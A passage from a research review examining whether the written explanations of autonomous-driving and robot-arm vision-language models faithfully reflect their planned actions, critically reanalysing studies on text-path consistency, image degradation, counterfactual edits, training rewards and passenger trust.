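The model's own errors can have the same effect. On one of the empty simulated roads, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that were not there, and got stuck in all four attempts. When the researchers replaced its text with the sentence about a clear road, which had been dangerous in front of a pedestrian, it finished the route every time. Trinh and colleagues likewise found that correct text helped their robot succeed despite a bad instruction, but false object names in the text cut its success by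 20.8 points when the instruction was right.

Nguyen and colleagues present ORION as the opposite case, a model whose text explains little but whose driving is robust to errors in that text, though their results support only the first claim. When the text described an imaginary pedestrian, ORION sped up instead of braking, and when the text was a single repeated word, it slowed down. Its planner responds to the text's wording and length but not its meaning. A design that traded explanation for robustness would keep the text out of the planner altogether, as Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues did in 2018.

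A possible compromise, based on Alpamayo-1.5, is for text to guide the car only when the visual evidence is weak. Such a car would be safer than one that always followed its text, but its explanations would be harder to use. The same confidently worded sentence might affect the plan at one crossing but not at the next, and a passenger couldn't tell whether it had.

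## Do the explanations stay true to the scene when the images change?

A written explanation can mislead a passenger by leaving out a pedestrian or describing a stop the car never makes. Mayumu and colleagues looked for both faults in Alpamayo-R1, then degraded its camera images to see whether its text and path changed together. They ran the model three times on each of 100 recorded clips, with a different random seed each time.

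### Objects named and objects missed

They scored each text against automatic labels of the objects around the car, using their grounding measure:

F = |M ∩ S| / |M ∪ R|

Here M is the set of objects the text mentions, S is the set of labelled objects in the scene, and R contains those close enough to count as relevant. Suppose the relevant objects are a car ahead, a pedestrian and a car crossing from the left, and the model writes "slow down for the car ahead and the tram" when there is no tram. Only the car ahead is both mentioned and present, while four objects are mentioned or relevant, so F = 1/4. Leaving out the tram would raise the score only to 1/3, because the text would still omit the pedestrian and the crossing car.

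Alpamayo-R1 averaged 35.3% on this measure over the 282 runs with labelled obstacles. Mayumu and colleagues report an overall fidelity of 42.5%, but only half of that figure concerns the scene. It is the average of the 35.3% and a score of 49.6% for how often the path performed the stated action.

The low object score probably comes mostly from omissions. The researchers found 25 invented objects, a rate of 8.9%. Mentions of a vehicle ahead matched the labels 98.1% of the time, and mentions of crossing traffic matched them 75.4% of the time.

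In 94 of the 282 runs, a third, the text failed to mention a pedestrian whom the researchers counted as relevant. Some of the 282 runs may have had no pedestrian nearby, so the rate among runs with one could be higher. But the researchers counted anyone within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side, even a person walking along the pavement behind it. NVIDIA trained the model to name the causes of one decision, and a good explanation of that kind would leave such a person out. The 94 omissions also don't show that the planner overlooked anyone, because it can take account of a pedestrian whom the text doesn't mention.

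Runs that scored below 50% overall had an average path error of 2.278 metres, compared with 1.694 metres for the rest. Mayumu and colleagues therefore treat fidelity as a predictor of safety. Difficult scenes could explain the link, since a busy junction has more objects to omit and is harder to plan for. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) found in *When and How Severely* that the same model's path error ranged from 1.31 metres when keeping a lane to 3.11 metres when turning right.

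### Stops that the path doesn't make

The path did not include a stop in 37.9% of the cases where the text described one, and it did not include slowing in 31% of the cases where the text described slowing. These mismatches are more worrying than the missing pedestrians, because a supervising driver who hears "stop" may wait for the car to brake.

The test was strict, however, because the planned path had to end almost at a standstill. A car that starts at 15 metres per second and brakes at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared needs 7.5 seconds to stop, but the path lasts only 6.4. The car would still be moving at 2.2 metres per second when the path ended, so the test would count the stated stop as a failure. The sample may also be small, since 11 failures in 29 stated stops would give the same percentage.

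The study's average consistency of 48.3% is less informative than the rates for particular manoeuvres. Mayumu and colleagues rated 160 of the 300 runs (53.3%) as having low consistency but counted only 78 mismatches. At least 82 of the low scores must have another cause, perhaps texts in which the software recognised no manoeuvre it could test.

Agreement was 100% for the sideways manoeuvres, both keeping the lane and nudging. This conflicts with the direction test by Manalu and colleagues, in which the same model's path ended on the stated side only about half the time. That test could miss temporary nudges, but the 100% is questionable too. A nudge within a lane is often less than a metre, the threshold that Mayumu and colleagues set for a turn, and they give no separate rule for nudges. Some small nudges should have failed under the turn threshold, and if they used a looser one, the 100%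 may mean little.

They suggest that the model handles sideways movement better because its path generator has no explicit mechanism for committing to a speed. That seems doubtful because Alpamayo-R1's action expert outputs a list of accelerations, which directly determine the car's speed.

### Blurring the images

Mayumu and colleagues next blurred the front camera's images and covered 10% of each with a rectangle. They compared the new text and path with the originals in 265 runs.

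| | Path changed | Path did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Text changed | 221 runs, classed as "faithful" | 5 runs, "reason-only shift" |
| Text did not change | 38 runs, "silent failure" | 1 run, "robust" |

The silent failures make up 14.3% of the runs. Mayumu and colleagues consider them the most dangerous, because someone monitoring only the text would have no sign that the car's plan had changed.

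The 83.4% classed as faithful looks reassuring, but text and path would change together about as often if they had no connection. The text changed in 226 runs and the path in 259. If the two kinds of change were independent, the expected number of runs with both would be

265 · (226/265) · (259/265) ≈ 220.9

and the actual number was 221. Put another way, the path changed in 97.8% of the runs where the text changed and in 97.4% of the runs where it didn't. With only six unchanged paths, the experiment couldn't have detected a modest connection, so it doesn't rule one out either.

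The text also often changes without any blur. In 88 of the 100 clips, the three runs on the original images did not all produce the same text, although only the random seed differed. In each of those clips, either two or all three of the possible pairs of texts differed, so two runs on the same images produced different texts between 59% and 88% of the time. The text changed in 85% of blurred runs. Mayumu and colleagues don't say whether the blurred run reused the original's seed. If it didn't, random sampling could account for most or even all of the changes.

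Random sampling also changes the path. The researchers drew two paths for each blurred input and measured their spread, which averaged 0.978 metres. The two paths were therefore 1.4 or 2 metres apart on average, depending on how they computed the variance, even though the model received the same images both times. Some silent failures may therefore be ordinary variation between samples. Others may not be failures, since "keep distance to the car ahead" can correctly describe two somewhat different paths.

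### A condition that decorative reasoning meets

The study also proposes a mathematical condition for a perfectly faithful model:

I(R; T | X) ≈ 0

R is the reasoning text, T is the trajectory and X is the input. The quantity I is the mutual information, which measures how much someone who already knows the input can learn about the trajectory from the text. Mayumu and colleagues want it to be near zero because they think this means the scene determines the reasoning and the reasoning wasn't invented to justify the trajectory.

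A model with decorative reasoning also meets this condition. Suppose that, for one fixed scene, a car's text is "stop" in half of the runs and "continue" in the other half, but the car brakes every time. The text reveals nothing about the path, so I = 0. Now suppose another car produces the same two texts equally often and always does what its text states. In that case

I = 2 · ½ · log₂(½ / (½ · ½)) = 1 bit

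The car that acts on its text fails the condition, while the car that ignores its text passes. The condition does exclude models whose driving changes a lot with arbitrary changes in their text. That is sensible for safety, but such stability is different from faithfulness. If a model always produces the same text and path for a given input, I is zero however the two are connected.

### Noise, darkness and fog

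In *Lost in Fog*, a larger study of the same model, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 clips, first with clean images and then with each of eight degradations: four levels of noise, darkening, brightening, light fog, and heavy fog. They reset the random seed before every run, so any change in the text came from the change in the images.

The text changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 comparisons. In those cases the path deviated by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the text stayed the same. These figures are much larger than ordinary distances between paths because they combine all 64 points:

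D = √(Σ ‖aₜ − bₜ‖²)

Two paths that stay 1 metre apart have a D of 8 metres. If the gap instead grows evenly from zero, a D of 21.8 metres means the paths end about 4.7 metres apart, and a D of 4.1 metres means they end about 0.9 metres apart. Both the D values and the final gaps differ by a factor of about five.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also tested whether a change in the text could warn of an unsafe path. They classed a path as unsafe if D exceeded 5 metres, which they consider enough for a car to cross several lanes at highway speed. But if the gap between the two paths grows evenly, D reaches 5 metres when the paths end only 1.1 metres apart, so many of the "unsafe" paths were probably harmless.

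| Degradation | Text changed | D above 5 m | Alarms that were correct | Large deviations caught | False alarms when D was 5 m or less | Rise in average path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 18.1% | 18.8% | 81.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% | 0.01 m |
| Light fog | 16.9% | 18.1% | 81.9% | 76.5% | 3.7% | 0.06 m |
| Darkening | 39.0% | 51.7% | 84.2% | 63.5% | 12.8% | 0.05 m |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 47.3% | 84.1% | 60.0% | 10.2% | 0.09 m |
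| Heaviest noise | 52.7% | 70.6% | 84.9% | 63.3% | 27.1% | 0.30 m |

The alarm was most useful when the degradation was mild. Under the heaviest noise, 84.9% of alarms were correct, but large deviations were so common that random alarms would have been correct 70.6% of the time.

Across all eight conditions, the alarm missed 35.3% of the large deviations. In these roughly 2,470 cases (15% of all comparisons), the path moved noticeably but the text stayed identical. This is better evidence of silent failures than the 14.3% from the blurring test, because a new random seed can't have moved these paths.

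The last column of the table shows that even the heaviest noise raised the average distance from the human driver's path only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres. Many of the paths that moved must have been about as close to the human's path as before. An alarm based on changes in the text is therefore much better at showing that the plan has changed than that it has become worse.

### A warning that isn't a cause

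Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the link between changed text and changed path as a correlation. The same damaged images could change both separately, much as a visible pedestrian seems to affect ORION's text and path. If fog hides the car ahead, for example, the model may describe the lane as clear and also plan to speed up. The new text is then a good sign that the plan has changed, even if restoring the old text would not change the plan back.

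Changes in the two outputs were also correlated within each kind of degradation, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.64. The overall correlation therefore doesn't come only from mixing mild and severe conditions, which would produce a correlation by itself because heavier degradation changes both outputs more often.

Another experiment suggests that the presence of text makes some difference. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj cut the model's text off after a single token, its average path error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. This doesn't show that the meaning of the text mattered, because the error may have risen simply because the shortened text was an unfamiliar input, as in the deletion tests by Manalu and colleagues.

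The alarm compares two texts, one of which comes from clean images that a car in fog doesn't have, so a passenger couldn't benefit from it without extra equipment. The passenger hears only one text, and nothing in it indicates a problem. In one example with the heaviest noise, the original text was about keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead, but the new text included the statement that "no critical agent needs attention". Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that the model's confidence in such statements was essentially the same whether the images were clean or corrupted. They suspect that when the visual signal weakens, the model falls back on sentences that were common in its training.

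*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) describes the same behaviour in vision-language models that answer questions about driving. When the images were corrupted, the models often gave reasonable-sounding answers based on general knowledge. Some models' output included a warning that the answer might be unreliable, but mainly when the prompt mentioned the corruption.

### Editing what the explanation cites

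Blur and fog affect the whole image, so they can't test a particular stated reason. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, used the explanation to choose the edit. Their method has four steps:

1. A vision-language model answers a question about an image and then explains its answer.
2. A language model picks out the visual details that the explanation cites, such as a yellow traffic light.
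3. An image editor changes one of those details, for instance by making the light green, and leaves the rest alone.
4. The first model answers and explains again, and a language model judges the result.

Each edit scores one point only if the judge finds that the new answer fits the edit and the new explanation acknowledges it. On 120 questions about everyday images, the average score ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell to 0.555 when Qwen3-235B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model that chose the details and judged the answers, so the exact figures depend heavily on which model fills that role.

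This version was too strict because it required the output to change whenever a cited detail changed. A model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can rightly still call it a car after someone removes the headlights. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, where an unchanged answer passes if the remaining evidence supports it and the new explanation doesn't cite the missing headlights.

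The newer benchmark has 300 images, 80 of them driving scenes from DriveLM. On the driving scenes, the six models scored between 0.472 and 0.651, with margins of error too wide to rank them. Overall, the models corrected their answers more often than their explanations. After the first edit, for example, Gemma3-27B's answer was acceptable 62% of the time and its explanation only 46%. In a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's results, the automatic judge matched 83 of the 88 verdicts on which two human annotators agreed. The check on the edits is looser, since an edit can pass even if it alters almost 30% of the image outside the target area.

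Ding and colleagues treat a failure as evidence of unfaithfulness and a pass as showing only that no fault was detected. They are right to be cautious about passes, but failures are ambiguous too. In one of their examples, a model identifies a racket by its strings. After the editor replaces the strings with a solid surface, the model gives the same answer and still cites strings. The model may never have used the strings, or it may have wrongly detected strings in the edited image and relied on them both times. In the second case, its explanation of the edited image would be false about the image but faithful to the computation, like the explanation from the car that brakes for a figure on a poster.

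The 2025 results fit the idea that noticing the edit matters a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers passed 71.2% of the time and its explanations 74.3%. Both passed 67.4% of the time, compared with the 53% expected if the two were independent. A model can get both right if it notices the edit and will tend to get both wrong if it overlooks it, whether or not its answer depended on the reason it gave.

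### Answers and causes that vary between runs

Comparing one answer before an edit with one after it also assumes that the model would have repeated its first answer if the image had not changed. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* by asking multiple-choice questions about driving scenes several times, reordering the four options each time. GPT-4o answered 76.2% of the questions correctly in a single round, but only 66.1% correctly in every round. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 79.1% and 69.1%.

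Chang and colleagues attribute most of the drop to guessing, and a simple calculation supports them. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy in a single round is

k + (1 − k)/4

For GPT-4o this gives k ≈ 68%. Guesses are almost never right four times in a row, so accuracy over four rounds should also be about 68%. Guessing would then explain roughly 8 of the 10 points that GPT-4o lost, and a preference for options in certain positions could explain the rest. Newer models may guess less often. Still, a model asked to explain a lucky guess would have to make up its reasons.

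Planned paths vary in a similar way, which makes it hard to say which object caused a manoeuvre. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, erased objects one at a time from 210 street scenes and measured how far each removal moved the average path of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1. Erasing a red traffic light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one, which makes sense, but in one scene erasing a tennis racket had the largest effect.

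When the researchers repeated the test with three random seeds, only 39.7% of the objects ranked among the three most influential in their scene stayed in the top three. Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object. Noise is another likely explanation, because an average of a few sampled paths can shift by chance, and the model had only one still image from the front camera, with the other cameras blanked out. In either case, erasing the pedestrian once and comparing two paths would be a poor test of the sentence "I will slow down for the pedestrian". The researcher would need to compare many paths with the pedestrian to many without, and find a larger difference between the two sets than within them.

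## Can training or run-time checks make explanations faithful?

Developers have tried to make a model's explanations match its actions by rewarding agreement during training, rewarding consistency along the whole chain of reasoning, and checking each action against the text before carrying it out. All three can raise agreement without making the text a cause of the action. If a car brakes more often after its model generates "slow down for the pedestrian", the text may now influence the car's path, or the model may have become better at producing both from the images.

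### Rewarding agreement between text and path

After imitation learning, Alpamayo-R1 sometimes planned a path that did not match its text. At a stop sign, its text described stopping and then accelerating, but in its planned path the car stopped halfway and never moved off. To correct this, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning that favours the higher-scoring pairs of text and path for each scene (*Alpamayo-R1*).

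Part of the score is a grade for reasoning quality. A large reasoning model compares the text with the scene's reference explanation and gives it 0 to 5 points, with 5 for matching both the manoeuvre and its causes. The grade therefore rewards text that resembles a label about the human driver.

Another part of the score rewards consistency between the text and the planned path. Software converts the path into simple movements, such as gentle braking or steering left, and extracts the intended manoeuvre from the text. The pair scores 1 if the text and path match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. Vague text also scores 0 because the software can't find a manoeuvre in it. The rest of the score favours paths close to the human driver's and penalises collisions and jerky motion.

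NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Consistency | Path error (m) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for reasoning quality | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for reasoning quality and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 | 6.2% |
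| Plus rewards for reasoning quality, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 | 3.7% |

NVIDIA reports the rise in consistency from 0.62 to 0.85 as a 37% improvement. The fall to 0.53 when training rewarded only the reasoning is at least as informative. The text improved a great deal, but the path got slightly worse. If the path had followed the text, better text should have led to better paths. Some of the original agreement may have come from shared mistakes. In one scene, the model first overlooked some construction barriers and described ordinary driving. After the extra training, its text called for a nudge to the right. If its path went straight on both times, the text would have matched the path before the extra training and contradicted it afterwards.

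Adding the consistency reward may have trained the model to make its path follow its text, but the reported rise in agreement from 62% to 85% could also occur with no connection between the two. Suppose the model computes the text and the path separately, and each matches the human driver's manoeuvre 79% of the time. Both will match it, and so agree, in about 0.79² = 62% of scenes. If training raises each to 92%, they will agree in about 0.92² = 85%. The path did move closer to the human driver's, as this explanation would predict.

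It is also somewhat unclear which path the reward improves. NVIDIA explains that writing the path as tokens lets reinforcement learning adjust the language model directly. But the car follows the action expert's path, so any new link between the text and the written path would still have to carry over to the action expert.

Song and colleagues used reinforcement learning without a consistency reward, which left text and path poorly connected. Alpamayo-1.5 responds more strongly to edited text, but this may have other causes. So far, the evidence shows that NVIDIA's rewards make text and path agree, but it is still unclear whether they also make the text a cause of the path.

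### Rewarding the whole chain

Foutter and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning had improved Alpamayo's reasoning along with its driving. They ran the versions from before and after this training on 200 recorded scenes. For each scene, an annotator compared the two reasoning texts with the camera image and judged whether the texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Separately, the researchers recorded which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

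The later version often planned a better path even when its text was no better, and sometimes when its text was worse. But its steering improved most reliably when the annotator preferred the new text, so the two were somewhat related. Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive, and one person's judgements of 200 scenes, split into six categories, are too little evidence for a much stronger claim. The comparison also measures grounding, so it can't show whether either version used its text. Inserting the same false decisions into both versions would show whether reinforcement learning had strengthened the text's effect on the path.

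Foutter and colleagues conclude that rewarding good driving encourages functional reasoning, which improves performance, but not necessarily faithful reasoning. Rewarding a match between the stated decision and the path leaves the earlier reasoning steps unchecked. Their planner writes a description of the scene, a justification, and a decision about speed and steering, then outputs a path of 24 points. They trained a critic called Pinocchio, a small vision-language model, to check five pairs of these elements.

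| Pair that Pinocchio checks | How the pair could fail at a crossing |
|---|---|
| Image and scene description | The text describes a pedestrian, but the crossing is empty |
| Scene description and justification | The description mentions only a pedestrian, but the justification cites a red light |
| Justification and decision | The justification is to let the pedestrian cross, but the decision is to keep the current speed |
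| Decision and path | The decision is to yield, but the path keeps its speed |
| Justification and path | The justification calls for a full stop, but the path only slows a little |

A trace counts as consistent only if every pair passes:

F = R₁ · R₂ · R₃ · R₄ · R₅

Each R is 1 for a consistent pair and 0 for an inconsistent one. Foutter and colleagues argue that a model that is faithful in their strict sense must have F = 1. Each stage of such a model depends only on the stage before it, so anything in a later stage must have come through the earlier ones, and a perfect judge would find every pair consistent. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model can produce a perfect trace and still choose its path without using it.

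The argument that a faithful explanation must pass the check assumes that each stage depends on the *meaning* of the one before. Without that assumption, an explanation that fails the check is still a bad one, but it may be faithful. A model that always turned left after writing "turn right" would fail even though its action depended completely on its text. The car that brakes for a figure on a poster would also fail, even if its sentence about a pedestrian caused the braking.

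During training, Foutter and colleagues combined the critic's judgements with a reward for accurate driving:

reward = −ADE + Σ log cᵢ

Here cᵢ is Pinocchio's estimate of the probability that pair i is consistent. They also rewarded the correct format. They trained on American recordings, then tested the planner on about 20,000 scenes from Germany and 15,000 new ones from the United States.

| Main reward after imitation learning | Path error, Germany (m) | All five pairs consistent, Germany | All five pairs consistent, US |
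|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 | 27.7% | 31.8% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 | 43.4% | 47.4% |
| Similarity to reference reasoning, as NVIDIA uses | 4.28 | 57.5% | 62.4% |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio's judgements | 4.32 | 61.4% | 64.8% |

Foutter and colleagues report gains in faithfulness of 4% over the similarity reward and 18% over the path reward. These figures are percentage-point differences on the German scenes. On the American scenes, the lead over the similarity reward was only 2.4 points.

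Rewarding path accuracy alone raised consistency by almost 16 points, although the reward did not assess the reasoning. Most of the improvement was in the two pairs that include the path. For example, the share of paths that fitted the decision rose from 60.1% to 73.6%, while the share of descriptions that fitted the image rose only from 48.0% to 51.7%. Text and path can evidently agree more often just because the planner drives better.

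### What a critic's score can show

Pinocchio was trained on judgements by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large commercial model. On 100 traces, Gemini's judgements matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. Pinocchio averaged 87% accuracy on new examples. It was weakest on the scene description and the justification, and on those pairs the planner rewarded by Pinocchio did worse than the one with the similarity reward.

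The planner learned to satisfy a critic that imitates Gemini, and Gemini also graded the final results. A gain of 18 points is probably too large to come only from learning Gemini's preferences, but a gain of 2 to 4 points could. Human grades for the trained planners would help settle this.

Even perfect grades would measure only plausibility, because Pinocchio, like human raters, has no access to the system's computation. It receives the image, the text and the path, and can detect some contradictions among them. Training against it removes those contradictions, so an explanation that remains unfaithful will have fewer visible faults.

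One comparison planner's training came closer to targeting cause and effect, because its reward involved swapping in different reasoning. It scored 43.9% on the German scenes, about the same as the planner with the path reward. But the score measures agreement, so it would not show whether the path had come to depend more on the text.

Foutter and colleagues also had Gemini add a hazard, such as a fire, a wrong-way vehicle or a falling cyclist, to 66 German images, then judge whether the text and the path responded to it. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's text described yielding to the cyclist, but its path steered without slowing. The planner trained with Pinocchio mentioned the cyclist and braked.

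The planner's text and path responded together in 7.6% of the altered scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. This is the reported 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes against three, which could easily be chance. The separate figures are more revealing. The planner's text responded to the hazard in about 12 of the 66 scenes and its path in about 21. If the two responses were independent, they would coincide in

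12 · 21 / 66 ≈ 3.8 scenes

The joint count of five is barely higher. To be counted, a scene's text also had to give the hazard as the reason for the manoeuvre, so the true overlap may be somewhat larger. Still, in most scenes where the path reacted properly to the hazard, the explanation did not properly account for it, even after training designed to keep the two consistent.

Pinocchio checks far more of an explanation than NVIDIA's consistency rule does, but like that rule, it rewards agreement between the text and the planner's path. The planner can therefore earn the reward by changing either one.

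### Robot arms that reason at every step

It is easy to see whether a robot arm picked up the object named in the text. Many such robots use embodied chain-of-thought. *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a fixed series of notes that the model writes before each movement. The notes restate the task, set out a plan, name the current sub-task, give a movement command and list what the camera shows.

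Writing the notes took about 5 seconds per step. Duan and colleagues found that only 8.4% of the plan changed from one step to the next, so they let the model reuse its earlier notes while it wrote the new ones in parallel. This cut the time to 2.2 seconds. Also letting the arm move without waiting for the new notes cut it to 0.7 seconds. Average success on simulated tasks rose from 70.3% to 80.0% with the first change and was 77.5% with both.

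To check whether the arm still used its notes, they made the model choose an action early, after only the first i notes, and compared it with the action it chose after all of them:

AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

The formula adds up the absolute differences between the components of the final action, A, and the early action, Aᵢ. If the full notes lead to a movement 3 centimetres to the left, and the early action differs only in moving 1 centimetre to the left, the score is 2 centimetres. Duan and colleagues call this score "action faithfulness" and interpret a high value as evidence that the later notes mattered.

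The score was notably low when the model acted with no notes, meaning that its action was fairly close to the one it chose after writing everything. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because the model started out as OpenVLA, which acts without reasoning. If so, the model retained a way of choosing actions that doesn't need the notes. The higher scores after a few notes are also ambiguous, because a half-finished series of notes is an unfamiliar input.

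The version that didn't wait for new notes generally scored lower, probably because its actions relied on notes about an earlier moment. Making reasoning fast enough for a moving robot may therefore weaken the connection between its reasoning and its actions, which early answering is meant to measure.

### Choosing the action that fits the plan

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, tried to enforce the connection while the robot works. Their arm often wrote a correct plan and then did something else, such as grasping the cream cheese after writing that it needed the soup. Their method leaves the trained model as it is and adds a check:

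1. The model writes the next step of its plan, such as "pick up the alphabet soup".
2. It generates ten possible sequences of actions for that step.
3. A simulator predicts where each sequence would lead.
4. GPT-4o looks at images of the starting point and the predicted result, and judges whether the result fulfils the written step.
5. The arm carries out the first sequence that passes.

Wu and colleagues tested this in simulation on household tasks, such as putting two groceries in a basket or two coffee pots on a stove, with 50 trials per task. The table compares one reasoning model, trained on their largest dataset, with and without the check.

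| Tasks | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Ten familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Same tasks, reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Same tasks, objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Same tasks, other objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
| Same tasks, new camera angle and background | 25% | 45% |
| Thirteen new combinations of familiar skills | 38% | 53% |

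The check helped in every row, but it can only choose among the sequences the model generates. With the smallest training set, it didn't improve success on new combinations (16% with the check, 18% without).

The result for the new camera angle shows the same limit. If the ten attempts had succeeded or failed independently and GPT-4o had always judged correctly, the arm would have completed at least 76% of the trials, based on its success rates for the individual tasks without checking. It completed 45%. Either the attempts tended to fail together, or GPT-4o often misjudged them. Wu and colleagues mention that GPT-4o had trouble with hidden objects and with telling whether the gripper was touching something.

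Here the written step does become a cause of the action. If the text named the butter instead of the soup, GPT-4o would look for a different result, and the arm would carry out a different sequence, provided the network that generates the sequences had generated one. This holds even if that network ignores the text completely.

But the check covers only what the robot is going to do. A similar check in a car could ensure that "I will slow down because a pedestrian is crossing" leads the car to slow, but the car would pass even if the pedestrian had no influence on its decision. If the decision were wrong, the check would also reject paths that might have corrected it.

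A car would be much harder to check. Wu and colleagues predicted outcomes by running copies of the simulator the arm was working in, so their predictions were essentially perfect, whereas a car would have to predict what other road users will do. Each GPT-4o judgement also took 7 to 10 seconds, longer than the 6.4 seconds an Alpamayo path covers.

*From Reasoning to Action* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) moves the check into training so that the arm needs only one attempt. The model generates several actions and predicts an image of each result. Training rewards the model when an action matches the movement in the text and the gripper ends up near the stated point. A small added network then learns which random starting values lead to well-matched actions.

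In training, the text describes the demonstrated movement, so the arm could earn the reward by imitating the demonstration. But Zhang and colleagues report that their arm could also carry out reasoning supplied by a more powerful model in new situations. Because that text came from outside the arm's own model, this is better evidence that text directs the action than a high agreement score would be.

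### Criticising a plan before driving it

In *Counterfactual VLA*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a driving model to check its own plans. The model first writes a timetable of actions for the next 6.4 seconds, for example to keep its speed for 0.9 seconds and then accelerate. It can then either generate the driving path directly or first write a criticism of the timetable and a corrected version. In one scene, a pedestrian was crossing, but the first timetable didn't include slowing down. The model's criticism mentioned the pedestrian, and the corrected timetable was to slow down and wait.

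To teach this, Peng and colleagues looked for scenes in which the model's path improved when they gave it the human driver's timetable. A larger model then explained why the original timetable was worse. It was given both timetables, so its criticisms are rationalizations of a known correction.

The same procedure provides good evidence that the timetable affects the path. In a version without self-criticism, replacing the model's own timetable with the correct one cut the error of the best of six paths from 0.84 to 0.48 metres. The images and the car's recent motion stayed the same, so the text must have caused the improvement. The timetable is probably easier to follow than an ordinary sentence because it gives each manoeuvre a start and an end.

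The evidence for the criticism itself is weaker.

| Version, without route information | Best-of-six path error (m) | Average path error (m) | Scenes with a criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable only | 0.841 | 1.622 | 0% |
| Trained to criticise, but prevented from doing so | 0.790 | 1.489 | 0% |
| Trained to criticise, free to choose | 0.765 | 1.561 | 15% |
| Trained to criticise, forced to do so every time | 0.932 | 2.114 | 100% |

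When the model wrote no criticism, it kept about two-thirds of the improvement in best-of-six error, so most of the improvement came from the extra training. Average error was lowest without criticism. Forcing the model to write criticism made its timetables less like the human driver's and its paths worse. The supplement to *Counterfactual VLA* also reports that giving criticism more weight in training made the model write it more often, in 23% of scenes, but slightly reduced path accuracy.

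These results suggest that revising the timetable can make the path better or worse, but they don't show that the stated reason causes the revision. Once the model starts a criticism, it might make the same revision regardless of the criticism's content. Peng and colleagues could test this by replacing "a pedestrian is crossing" with an irrelevant remark, keeping the original timetable, and checking whether the model still decides to slow down.

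## Do explanations make people trust automated vehicles more?

People expect to trust an automated vehicle more if it explains itself. In *What's Happening*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025) surveyed 30 people who had ridden in or learned about automated vehicles, and 27 expected explanations to raise their trust. Experiments with accurate explanations have found smaller and less consistent gains, which seem to depend on what the explanation contains and when it is given.

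The survey result is weak evidence because the researchers asked directly whether trust would increase if the vehicle explained why it was steering or slowing, a wording likely to produce a yes. They then ran an experiment with 20 volunteers, one of whom dropped out. The volunteers sat in front of three screens for three simulated rides: one in clear weather, one in rain and snow, and one in which a pedestrian suddenly appeared. At least a day later, they repeated the rides with a map, an overhead view of the surroundings, and text and speech from GPT-4. The share who rated their trust at three or less out of five fell from 47.4% to 14.2%.

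No group repeated the rides without explanations, so some of the change may come from familiarity. Five people also seem to be missing from the second session's figures. The percentages for the first session fit 19 people, but those for the second fit 14 (64.3%, for example, is 9 out of 14 but not a whole number out of 19). If all five were among the nine who gave low ratings at first, the share of low ratings would have fallen from 47% to 29% without anyone changing their mind.

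Before trying the overhead view and the language model's explanations, the same volunteers had also rated how much they expected to trust each. For rain and snow, 74% expected to trust the overhead view, but only 50% did after using it. Trust in the language model's explanations rose from 68% to 93%. The sample is too small to establish the size of either change, but the results are a reason not to assume that surveys about imagined explanations predict how much people will trust real ones.

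### Announcing an action and giving a reason

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) reports an early experiment that separated telling drivers what the car is doing from telling them why. In a driving simulator, 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, but the car braked automatically when a collision was imminent, for instance with debris or a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, a quarter of the students heard "Car is braking", a quarter heard "Obstacle ahead", a quarter heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the rest heard nothing.

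Afterwards the students rated how well the words "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" described the car. Koo and colleagues treat the result as a measure of trust in the system. Students who heard a reason gave the car 24.32 points on average, and those who didn't gave it 21.35. These figures must be totals out of 40, since each rating went up to 10. Dividing the gap by the typical spread between students gives the standard measure of effect size:

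d = (24.32 − 21.35) / 5.2 ≈ 0.57

This is a moderate effect. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average student who heard a reason trusted the car more than about 70% of those who heard none did.

The messages also affected how the students steered. Those who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard the full sentence. Koo and colleagues suggest that the bare announcement made drivers passive, as if the car had taken over the steering too. They call the full sentence the safest message, but running over the road edge was the only one of six driving measures that differed significantly. Among students who didn't hear the announcement, hearing a reason made no difference. The result is therefore better evidence against announcing an action alone than for preferring the full sentence to silence.

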